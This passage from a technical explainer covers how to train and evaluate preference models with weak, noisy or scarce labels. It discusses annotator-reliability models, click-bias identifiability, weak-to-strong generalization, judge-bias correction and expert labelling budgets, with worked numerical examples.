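The gain from pseudo-labels first grows as labels are added, presumably because a model with more labels produces better pseudo-labels, and then vanishes once the labels alone are enough. Real tasks should follow the same pattern if labels eventually suffice, but the peak could come at a very different number of labels. In SURF's walking task, the gain was largest at the smallest budgets, 50 and 100 comparisons. On Reddit summaries, the gain for seen users was 1.3 points with 100 labels per person and 1.8 with 150, though the difference between the two is well within the uncertainty.

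SSPO still led when trained on all 61,135 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, with a win rate of 32.4% against 26.2% for SPA, in which the assistant writes and labels additional responses. However, SPA did not use the UltraChat answers, and Lee and colleagues did not test imitation with this many labels. The lead may come mostly from the extra text, as it did with fewer labels.

In another version of the word experiment, Lee and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in half of the labelled pairs, so the labels contained no information about which word was better. SSPO was still 75.7% accurate with ten labelled pairs. That accuracy must have come from something other than the labels, perhaps GPT-2's existing tendencies, the choice of training settings or luck, though Lee and colleagues present it as robustness to noise. Accuracy fell to 65.6% with 50 pairs and 56.3% with 100, as the model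 had more meaningless labels to fit.

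## Learning a ranking from weak or conflicting judges

Many developers have plenty of labels, perhaps a million comparisons from crowd workers, search clicks or an older model, but may not know which of these judges are competent. More labels don't remove a mistake that the judges share, so the developer needs another way to separate the quality of the answers from the judges' habits.

### Reliability from agreement

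Annotators' agreement with one another can reveal how accurate each of them is, even if nobody knows a single correct answer. Suppose annotator $k$ picks the better response with probability $\eta_k$, and the annotators make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a_{kl}$ satisfies

$$2a_{kl}-1=(2\eta_k-1)(2\eta_l-1).$$

With three annotators, the unknown accuracies of the second and third cancel:

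$$(2\eta_1-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.64, so annotator 1 is either 90% or 10% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% or 20% for annotator 2 and 70% or 30% for annotator 3. The agreement rates show how far each annotator's accuracy is from 50%, but not whether all three are usually right or all three are usually wrong.

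Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built this idea into the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives the probability that annotator $k$ reports a preference for $i$ over $j$ as

$$P_k(i\succ j)=\eta_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j-s_i),$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of the two items. An annotator with $\eta_k=1$ follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At $\eta_k=0.5$ the probability is one half whatever the scores, so that person's labels have no effect on the ranking. At $\eta_k=0$ the model reads every label in reverse. Training alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the reliabilities, and normally starts by assuming that everyone is perfect. The method is still in use as a baseline, for example in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*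 (2026).

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who supplied 4,000 labels on 100 items. The table shows the percentage of item pairs that each method ranked correctly. In the last column, training started from each annotator's accuracy on five "gold" pairs with known answers.

| Average accuracy of annotators | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone assumed perfect | Crowd-BT, five gold pairs per annotator |
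|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| 67 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 33 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |
| 17 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 87.8 |

In the last two rows, Crowd-BT without gold pairs found nearly the right ranking, but in reverse order. Reversing the rankings would change its scores from 10.9% to 89.1% and from 12.2% to 87.8%, so the gold pairs helped almost entirely by correcting the direction. The result in the 50% row was probably partly luck. Plain Bradley–Terry scored slightly above chance there, which suggests that this particular group was right more often than wrong. With another group, Crowd-BT might have reversed the ranking.

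If all 100 annotators answer the same five gold pairs, an expert needs to label only those five. Chen and colleagues also suggest doing without the expert by treating a pair as gold when more than ten people have judged it and at least 90% agree. That saves money, but it brings back the assumption that the majority is right.

The gain was smaller with real people. When 624 annotators made 12,728 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.8%. Most of these annotators were good, so there was little to correct.

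### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a judge

A related model gives each annotator a signed trust value $\alpha_k$ and sets

$$P_k(i\succ j)=\sigma\bigl(\alpha_k(s_i-s_j)\bigr).$$

The two formulas model different kinds of mistake. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with $\eta_k=0.8$ gets about a fifth of comparisons wrong even when one response is far better, as a careless person might. Under the signed form, an annotator with positive trust is nearly always right when one response is far better and errs mainly when the two are close in quality.

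Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, used the signed form to train simulated robots from comparisons of their behaviour. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a neural reward model and the trust values together. Write $\Delta R$ for the reward model's current gap between two behaviours, and let $y$ be 1 if the annotator prefers the first and 0 otherwise. Each label then moves the annotator's trust in proportion to

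$$\bigl[y-\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta R)\bigr]\Delta R.$$

Suppose the reward model scores the first behaviour 2 points above the second, and the annotator's trust is zero. Choosing the first behaviour raises their trust by one unit, and choosing the second lowers it by one. An annotator who usually agrees with the reward model gains positive trust, so their labels count for more. One who answers at random stays near zero and has little influence. One who consistently disagrees gets negative trust, and the model reverses their labels instead of discarding them.

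A hostile annotator can be more useful than a random one. With two reliable annotators, three random ones and 500 comparisons, a simulated walking robot scored 263. When a hostile annotator replaced one of the random ones, the robot scored 533. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, and each figure is an average of only five runs.

The formula depends only on the product $\alpha_k\Delta R$, so reversing the sign of all rewards and all trust values leaves every probability unchanged. Unlabelled comparisons can't identify a scale's direction for the same reason. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting the reward model with equal scores for everything and all annotators with the same positive trust, so the first update is in effect an equal vote. Later updates raise the trust of annotators who agree with the result.

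Hosseini and colleagues tested every possible mix of reliable, random and adversarial annotators in groups of ten. When reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, the method found the right orientation in about 99% of runs. At a tie it did so about half the time, and when adversarial annotators outnumbered reliable ones it learned the reversed reward. The researchers call the requirement a reliable majority, but reliable annotators need to outnumber only the adversarial ones, because random annotators barely affect the vote. A large random group can still make the result less certain near a tie.

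A reliable majority isn't always enough. With three reliable annotators and one adversary, the method succeeded in all 200 runs, but a version that started with large random rewards succeeded in only 36%. Those starting rewards caused it to give some annotators too much weight before the majority vote could determine the ranking's direction.

These experiments used only simulated annotators, and the main kind of adversary was wrong about everything. Crowd workers who compare chatbot answers are more likely to be right about most answers but share a bias toward some feature, which a single trust value per person can't represent.

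### Three annotators with the same weakness

Suppose five annotators compare pairs of answers from a large pool. In 20% of the comparisons, a short answer is better than a padded one. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 always choose the padded answer in these comparisons, while 4 and 5 choose the short one. All five judge the other comparisons correctly.

Annotators 1 and 2 always agree with each other, and each agrees with annotator 4 on 80% of comparisons. The formula for three annotators then estimates that annotator 1 is 100% accurate and annotator 4 is 80% accurate, when the true accuracies are the reverse. It assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but the first three make the same mistakes.

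Crowd-BT makes the same error. Its first fit follows the majority and ranks padded answers too high. Judged against that ranking, the first three annotators look perfect and the other two look careless, so the next fit gives the two careful annotators less influence. More labels from the same five people would make these false estimates more precise. This happens even though every annotator is right at least 80% of the time. Having a reliable majority keeps the overall scale from being reversed, but the majority is still wrong about padded answers.

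Suppose an expert labels ten random comparisons, and in two of them the worse answer is padded. Annotators 4 and 5 match the expert on all ten, and the others match on eight. We can estimate accuracy as $(\text{matches}+1)/12$, which avoids treating anyone as infallible after ten comparisons and gives 11/12 and 9/12. An independent vote with accuracy $\eta$ is usually weighted by its log-odds, $\ln(\eta/(1-\eta))$, which is 2.40 for each careful annotator and 1.10 for each of the others. On a padded comparison, the two careful annotators outweigh the other three by 4.80 to 3.30, so the short answer wins. Accuracy over the whole pool rises from 80% to 100%.

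Ten expert labels can correct thousands of crowd labels because a developer can use them to judge the annotators as well as the comparisons. If the developer only added the ten labels to the training data, they would have little effect because the crowd's labels far outnumber them.

The result is fragile with only ten comparisons. If only one of them had involved a padded answer, the three biased annotators would still have outvoted the other two, by 4.83 to 4.80. Ten random comparisons include at least two with a padded answer 62% of the time, and twenty do so 93% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that the weights treat the three biased annotators as independent, although the second and third add no information to the first. Reweighting also requires at least one annotator who is right. If all five liked padding, no set of positive weights would favour the short answer, and the preference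 model would have to be trained directly on the expert labels.

### Separating position from relevance in clicks

Search engines collect a very cheap kind of label, the click, but users click on a result partly because it's near the top. The standard model treats the click rate as a product,

$$c(x,t)=r(x)\,o(t),$$

where $r(x)$ is the chance that a document is relevant to the query and $o(t)$ is the chance that users notice a result shown under condition $t$, such as its position on the page.

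Suppose document A always appears first and gets clicks from 30% of users, while document B always appears second and gets clicks from 20%. If 60% of users notice the first result and 40% notice the second, both documents have a relevance of 50%. If instead 90% notice the first and 25% notice the second, A has a relevance of 33% and B has a relevance of 80%. Collecting more clicks with the documents in the same order would not show which explanation is correct, because both give the same click rates.

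We can compare the relevance of the two documents by showing A in second place to some users. The documents are equally relevant if 20% of those users click A, while B is much more relevant if only about 8% do.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, worked out when a whole data set permits this kind of inference. In their graph, each node is a condition, and an edge links two nodes if the same query and document features appear under both. The clicks determine relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if the graph is connected. If the graph has $K$ separate pieces, $K-1$ well-chosen swaps are enough to join them.

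In a simulation with two pieces, a standard algorithm predicted clicks almost perfectly, but its relevance estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true relevance. Checking click predictions alone would not have revealed this problem. After one swap, with enough clicks on the new placement, the correlation was 1.00.

Real data can be much more fragmented. In TianGong-ST, a public set of search logs, Chen and colleagues found 2,900 separate pieces when they counted both position and type of result as conditions. Some conditions also can't be swapped. They instead assume that users notice results equally often under two similar conditions, which joins pieces without new data. On a Yahoo data set with 5,000 simulated contexts, this assumption raised the correlation only from 0.750 to 0.771. Ignoring the bias gave 0.765, so the standard correction was slightly worse than no correction until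 the graph was connected.

The principle applies directly to preference models when a developer can change the source of a bias without changing the answers. For example, a developer can show each pair in both orders, or have different annotators judge some of the same pairs. Hosseini and colleagues' proof that comparisons determine rewards and trust, apart from scale and direction, requires this overlap between annotators. Swaps need no expert and, unlike averaging, work on systematic errors. But a developer can't swap the lengths of two answers without rewriting them. And clicks still reveal only what users judge relevant, which may differ from a doctor's judgement.

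### A ranker that surpassed its teacher

A developer with a single weak judge has no disagreements to examine. A model trained on that judge's labels can still outperform the judge, as Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues (2017) showed for search in *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*.

Their teacher was BM25, a formula that scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, adjusted for rare words and long documents. They ran more than six million real queries through BM25 and trained neural networks to reproduce its rankings. They then tested the networks against human relevance judgements on two collections, one of news articles and one of web pages. The table gives mean average precision, multiplied by 100, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

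| Ranker | News articles | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 25.0 | 10.2 |
| Network given the quantities that BM25 uses | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| Network given word counts | 22.5 | 8.9 |
| Network that learns its own representation of words | 28.4 | 13.9 |

BM25 matches words literally, so a search for "car insurance" can miss a page about cover for automobiles. A network that learns its own representation can place words with similar uses close together. For such a network, BM25's missed synonyms are probably errors that vary irregularly from query to query, and training on millions of queries averages them out. The training objective also mattered. When the same kind of network was trained to predict BM25's exact scores instead of the order of documents, its precision on news articles was only 24.2, slightly below BM25's.

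The student still depended on its teacher, because it only reordered the 2,000 documents that BM25 ranked highest for each query. Dehghani and colleagues also found that networks trained on a limited number of human judgements did better if they were first trained on BM25's labels. In *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a pretrained language model learned from several weak signals at once. It beat BM25 on three data sets and earlier fully supervised systems on two of them. Several signals help most when they fail on different queries.

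### When a student can surpass a weak teacher

A theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) makes the condition more precise for regression, where a model predicts a number. Let $E$ be a model's average squared error against the truth, and let $D$ be the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and its teacher's labels. Then

$$E_{\text{student}}\le E_{\text{teacher}}-D.$$

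If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the student differs from the teacher's labels by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

Geometry explains this if we treat everything the student can learn as a convex region that contains the truth. The teacher's labels lie outside the region because they include errors that the student can't represent. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest the labels, and that point is closer to the truth than the labels are. If the student can also represent the errors, the labels lie inside the region, the student copies them exactly, and $D$ is zero.

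A large language model can represent a preference for padding more easily than a teacher's arbitrary mistakes, so the theorem gives some hope of correcting irregular errors but little of correcting shared preferences like this one. It doesn't apply directly to preference models, which learn from choices rather than by minimizing squared error.

Disagreement with the teacher doesn't by itself show that a model has improved on it. Dehghani and colleagues' networks that took the same inputs as BM25 overfitted the training labels, so they disagreed with BM25 on new queries and ranked documents worse.

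### Weak teachers and strong preference models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea on language models, including preference models. They trained a small model (the teacher) on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, and used its accuracy as the ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling that the student closes. Researchers report the same measure for label-free methods, except that the gap starts from an untrained model's accuracy. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 62% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

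| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some pairs of similar size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further training on text without preference labels |

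Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the results were weakest for preference modelling. Rewarding confidence raised the typical recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. No method had a comparable effect on preference modelling, and the chain of models didn't help it at all. One possible reason is that a pretrained model is better at predicting whether a film review is positive than which chatbot answer OpenAI's labellers would choose. The confidence method relies on the student's own initial predictions, so it should work only where those are usually right.

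The experiments also bear on whether more weak labels would help. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly recovers none of the gap. The student outperforms its teacher because training stops before it fully imitates the teacher. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the ChatGPT comparisons often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

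Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70% of comparisons and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the teacher's error on at least 10% of comparisons. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy. This is encouraging, but a small language model's errors may be unusually hard for a larger one to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors could be easier to imitate, because a model trained on human writing already represents how people think. This concern already applies to preference models trained on crowd workers' labels.

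The figures come from GPT-4-era models and may not hold for later ones. Wen and colleagues' results with Claude suggest that a stronger pretrained model can sometimes label the comparisons itself, without the weak teacher. Hosseini and colleagues describe two methods from 2026, RE-PO and RGPO, that estimate each annotator's reliability while training a language model and give less weight to doubtful feedback. Both infer reliability from the feedback itself, so they would probably count a taste that most annotators share as a sign of reliability.

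Developers can also use trusted labels to decide when to stop training. Czempin and colleagues (2025), whose method estimates annotators' expertise alongside the reward, choose which saved version of the model to keep by testing on a small trusted set. Burns and colleagues tried the same kind of selection with correct labels but called it cheating, because their set-up assumes that nobody has any. It would be legitimate for a developer who has some expert labels. On the ChatGPT comparisons, it raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points, which would be one point of accuracy with a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%.

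## How many expert labels are needed, and on which comparisons

A developer can use expert labels to pick the best saved version of a model, to correct the measured bias of a judge model, or to teach a model something it doesn't know. Picking and correcting often take a few hundred labels, however hard the subject is. Picking needs few because the saved versions already exist and the labels only measure how good each one is. Teaching takes more labels the more the model has to learn.

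### Choosing among existing models

Suppose a developer has $K$ preference models, perhaps trained without labels from different prompts, and experts label $m$ random comparisons. Model $k$ has a true accuracy of $a_k$ and a measured accuracy of $\hat a_k$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

$$P\left(|\hat a_k-a_k|\ge \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right)\le 2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}.$$

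The chance that at least one of the $K$ measurements is this far off is at most $K$ times as large. If none is, the model with the highest measured accuracy is less than $\Delta$ worse than the best one, since luck has raised its score by less than $\Delta/2$ and lowered the best model's by less than $\Delta/2$. To keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, the developer therefore needs

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

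With 16 models, $\Delta=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 324 labels. The table gives the number for other cases, again with $\delta=0.05$.

| Models to choose from | Within 20 points of the best | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 220 | 877 | 3,506 |
| 16 | 324 | 1,293 | 5,170 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 2,120 | 8,478 |

Adding candidates requires few extra labels, but greater precision requires many. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for any set of models. It requires 24 labels to choose between a scale and its reverse, a choice for which five labels left a 5.8% chance of error.

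The developer must fix the set of candidate models before looking at the labels, because the bound doesn't cover a model trained on the labelled comparisons. Selection also can't help if every candidate is poor, for instance if all 16 models prefer padded answers.

### Correcting a judge's measured bias

A developer who wants to know how often an assistant beats a baseline can ask a judge model for thousands of verdicts and then estimate how often the judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Let $\theta$ be the assistant's true win rate, $q_1$ the judge's accuracy on true wins and $q_0$ its accuracy on true losses. The judge reports a win rate of

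$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

If the win rate measured with the judge is 0.70, with $q_1=0.85$ and $q_0=0.75$, the true win rate is $0.45/0.60=0.75$. The same judge would overrate a weaker assistant, giving 55% to one that wins half the time. It also shrinks every difference in win rate to 60% of its true size, so a real gain of ten points appears as six.

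Estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ requires expert labels, and errors in those estimates carry over to the result. In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels for a 95% interval narrower than 0.1, but that example is favourable because the corrected score is zero and the interval can extend only upwards. For the assistant with a true win rate of 75%, their variance formula implies that a margin of ±5 points requires about 610 expert labels on randomly chosen comparisons, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Without the judge, experts could measure the win rate to the same precision with about 290 labels.

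The correction is still useful if the judge's error rates are the same for many assistants. In that case, 610 labels could serve for 20 assistants, while measuring each one separately with experts would take 5,800 labels in total. But a judge may be more lenient towards one assistant than another, so the developer has to check for this.

To measure a single assistant, it's better to combine the two sources. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method for pairing a few trusted labels with many cheap ones, uses the estimate

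$$\hat\theta=\bar s_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\left(\bar j_{\text{all}}-\bar j_{\text{labelled}}\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average expert verdict and $\bar j$ the average judge verdict. If the judge gives the labelled sample a higher win rate than it gives the whole set, the sample probably contains too many wins, and the formula lowers the experts' average. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the judge predicts the experts. In the example the best value is 0.54, and the number of expert labels falls from about 290 to about 200.

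Using the judge's verdicts without correction is riskier, because adding more verdicts narrows the error bars without removing the judge's bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that uncorrected verdicts produce too many false findings. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

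When labels are this scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a range that the labelled data make plausible. This can introduce a small bias, but it keeps a few unusual labels from producing absurd error rates. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all responses as one group.

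### When a judge saves at most half the labels

A better formula for combining the sources would not reduce the number of expert labels much further. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', no unbiased estimate can make one random expert label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

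labels. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task. Under those conditions the judge saves at most half the expert labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

To see why, suppose a preference model and a judge are each right on 90% of comparisons and never make the same mistake. They disagree on 20% of comparisons, and the judge is wrong in half of those, so only an expert can settle which one is right. Combined with the judge's verdicts, 100 expert labels measure the preference model's error rate as precisely as 180 expert labels alone. If the two models share half of their mistakes, 100 labels are only as informative as 125, because the judge agrees with some of the errors that the developer wants to count. Shared mistakes are likely when both models learned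 from similar text.

A weak judge can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of comparisons, and two preference models, one 90% accurate and the other 95%, are both right on all of those. The 90% model agrees with the judge on 90% of comparisons: the 80% where both are right and the 10% where both are wrong. The 95% model and the judge are both wrong on only 5%, so they agree on 85% and the better model looks worse. A developer who used this judge to track whether preference models were still improving could conclude that they were getting worse when they were getting better.

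Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on expert comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it assessed. The factor is also below two in the example with the 75% win rate. The judge there agrees with the experts on 82.5% of comparisons, but $\rho^2$ is 0.32, which gives a factor of only 1.47. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge becomes worthwhile at a $\rho^2$ of about 0.4 and is too poor to use below 0.2.

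The limit is higher when judging is much easier than the task itself. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the evaluated model could make each label as useful as up to four labels used without the judge. The theorem limits how many labels a developer can save when measuring a model, but not when training one.

### Teaching what the model does not know

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when experts give a judge some of the knowledge it needs to avoid mistakes, rather than only measuring those mistakes. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. The professionals also marked responses from six language models as correct or incorrect. Language models then judged the same responses with or without a reference answer.

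In one question, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 in April 2023 and $9,000 in both March 2024 and March 2025. Because telephones are low-value assets, an accounting standard lets the company spread the $21,000 total evenly, so the expense for the nine months of 2023 is $7,875. A label marking one response as better than another doesn't reveal this calculation, since the two responses probably also differ in length and layout. The reference answer shows the judge the correct figure and how to reach it.

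Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference for picking the correct response from a pair, kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly. If there were no ties and the correct response were equally likely to be in either position, those values would correspond to agreement on 93% and 58% of pairs. An expert's reference recovered much of the loss and could even make a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, more reliable than GPT-4o without a reference.

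The next table shows how much the quality of the reference matters. It covers only questions that GPT-4o could answer.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer, edited to make it wrong | 0.21 |

The uncertainty is 0.06 to 0.08 either way, so a verified model answer may be about as good as an expert's own. Where a model can answer at all, checking its answer usually takes less time than writing one. Skipping the check is risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 of the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

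In the hour an expert spends on one reference, they could instead label 6 to 12 comparisons at 5 to 10 minutes each. Six responses to a question form 15 pairs, so if the judge has to compare them all, the reference takes less expert time than labeling every pair. The judge can also use the reference for later responses to that question, but not for other questions. A developer could train a preference model on the verdicts of a judge that has references, but Krumdick and colleagues did not test whether the benefit would extend to questions without them.

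How much experts can still teach models depends on the field. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, each with a checklist for a good answer, written by 47 professionals. A question counted as solved if the answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general criteria. The best of six models, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9%. On a subset of 33 questions, human experts solved 92.4%, and evaluators who did not know the source preferred the expert's answer to every model's 74% of the time.

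The true gap is probably smaller. The experts who wrote the 33 answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the evaluators would look for. Each question was also rewritten, about 30 times on average, until an automatic grader found that a smaller model met no more than 60% of the checklist. On the general criteria, the experts averaged 4.33 and Fable 5 averaged 4.14. The researchers work for a company, Sovrano AI, and the questions cover one professional field.

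A model that can't write an expert's answer may still recognise one. When Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade all the answers, it ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts did, but it scored the best model too high and the worst too low on the general criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a less favourable result from law, where a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal examination differed substantially from the examining committee's.

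### Which comparisons to label

Expert labels help a developer choose between two preference models only on comparisons where the models disagree. Suppose one model is 80% accurate, the other is 75% accurate, and they disagree on 15% of comparisons. The better model is right in two thirds of the disagreements. If experts label 23 of these, the chance that a majority favours the worse model is below 5%. Collecting 23 disagreements by labelling comparisons at random would take about 150 labels, and the general bound requires 3,506. However, the 23 labels don't show how accurate either model is overall, because the two would score about 67% and 33% on that sample.

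Measuring overall accuracy requires a sample in which every comparison has a known chance of selection. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which an LLM judge rates all the items and experts then rate a sample. The analysis weights each expert rating by the inverse of its chance of selection. If experts label 10% of one kind of item and 50% of another, each label of the first kind counts for ten items and each label of the second kind counts for two.

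If reaching the desired precision without a judge takes $n^*$ expert ratings, using a judge lowers that number towards a minimum of $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ as the judge rates more items. For $n^*=200$ and $\rho^2=0.7$, the minimum is 60, and Kim calculates that 65 expert ratings are enough if the judge rates 2,000 items. Estimating $\rho^2$ requires a pilot study.

Experts should rate more of the items on which the judge predicts their ratings poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 items with a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 and 500 with a $\rho^2$ of 0.3. The best design needs 94 expert ratings, 33 from the more predictable half and 61 from the less predictable half. By the same formula, sampling both halves equally would take 101, so the best design saves only 7%. The saving is small because the best sampling rate grows with the square root of $1-\rho^2$, which makes it less than twice as high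 for the less predictable half. The largest saving that Kim reports is 12.9%, when the two values are 0.8 and 0.1. A bad allocation can require many more ratings. Taking 150 from the more predictable half and 45 from the less predictable half, 195 in all, gives the same precision as the 94.

Shen and colleagues group responses by the judge's confidence and estimate its error rates separately in each group. They either sample the groups in proportion to their size or collect more labels from groups where the labels are less certain. This version of their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. That figure includes the benefit of grouping and of restricting the error rates, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which responses to label.

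Active learning applies a similar idea to training, by asking experts to label the examples the model is least certain about. Kim's savings don't carry over to it, because they concern the precision of an average. For preference models, active learning also misses errors the model makes confidently. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the model made 150 confident errors about padding and 50 scattered ones among the 200 pairs it was unsure about. If experts label those 200 pairs, they find the 50 scattered errors but none of the padding errors, which more pseudo-labels would reinforce. If they label 200 random pairs, they find about 40 errors, of which about 30 involve padding.

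Developers can avoid this by spending part of the budget on disagreements between models, where labels are most informative, and part on random comparisons, including some on which every model is confident. If they suspect a bias towards length, they can also sample comparisons between short and long answers.

### When experts disagree or make mistakes

Experts often disagree about open-ended work, which makes their labels less reliable. In *No Free Labels*, three annotators judged whether each response was correct with the reference answer in front of them, and all three agreed on only 54% of responses. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, so their results describe the clearer cases. In *EuroExec*, two experts' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, they ordered a pair of answers the same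 way 67% of the time.

The judge model's rankings matched an individual expert's more closely, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.47, which means they agreed on 73.5% of pairs. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's exaggerated scores, but that coefficient depends only on order, so exaggeration alone wouldn't raise it. The judge may be more consistent than one expert. It may also have mostly ranked the six models in their usual order, which would match many experts' rankings without a careful reading of each answer.

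Random mistakes by experts increase the number of labels needed to choose between models. If experts err on 10% of comparisons, differences in measured accuracy shrink to 80% of their true size, and the earlier example requires 505 labels instead of 324. Having three experts label each comparison and taking the majority would reduce the error rate to 2.8%, but would require 1,089 labels on 363 comparisons. For choosing between models, labeling many comparisons once is therefore cheaper than labeling fewer comparisons several times. A small set of repeated labels is still useful for measuring how often experts disagree.

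More labels don't correct mistakes that experts share, such as those caused by skimming long answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the evaluators' biases and inconsistencies. The financial professionals were somewhat protected from shared mistakes because they could consult outside sources and were told to reject a response if any part was wrong. When an outcome shows which answer is right, as when code runs or a diagnosis is later confirmed, it is a better check than another opinion from the same profession.

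### Labels held back for testing

When a developer tests many models and picks the one with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose 16 preference models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a developer tests them on the same 100 labels. If their measurement errors are independent, the best will score about 78% by luck. Related models tend to err on the same comparisons, so the overstatement would usually be smaller, but measuring it requires labels that weren't used to choose the model. Arawjo observes that systems built around judge models rarely separate the data used to adjust the judge from the data used to validate it.

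The test labels should be a random sample of the comparisons the model will face, and the developer shouldn't use them to write prompts, set thresholds or decide when to stop training. For a model that is 80% accurate, about 250 such labels give a margin of error of ±5 points. Testing for a lasting gap between a label-free model and an expert-trained one takes more labels. If the true gap is 5 points and the models disagree on 15% of comparisons, a test with about 460 random labels has an 80% chance of detecting the gap.
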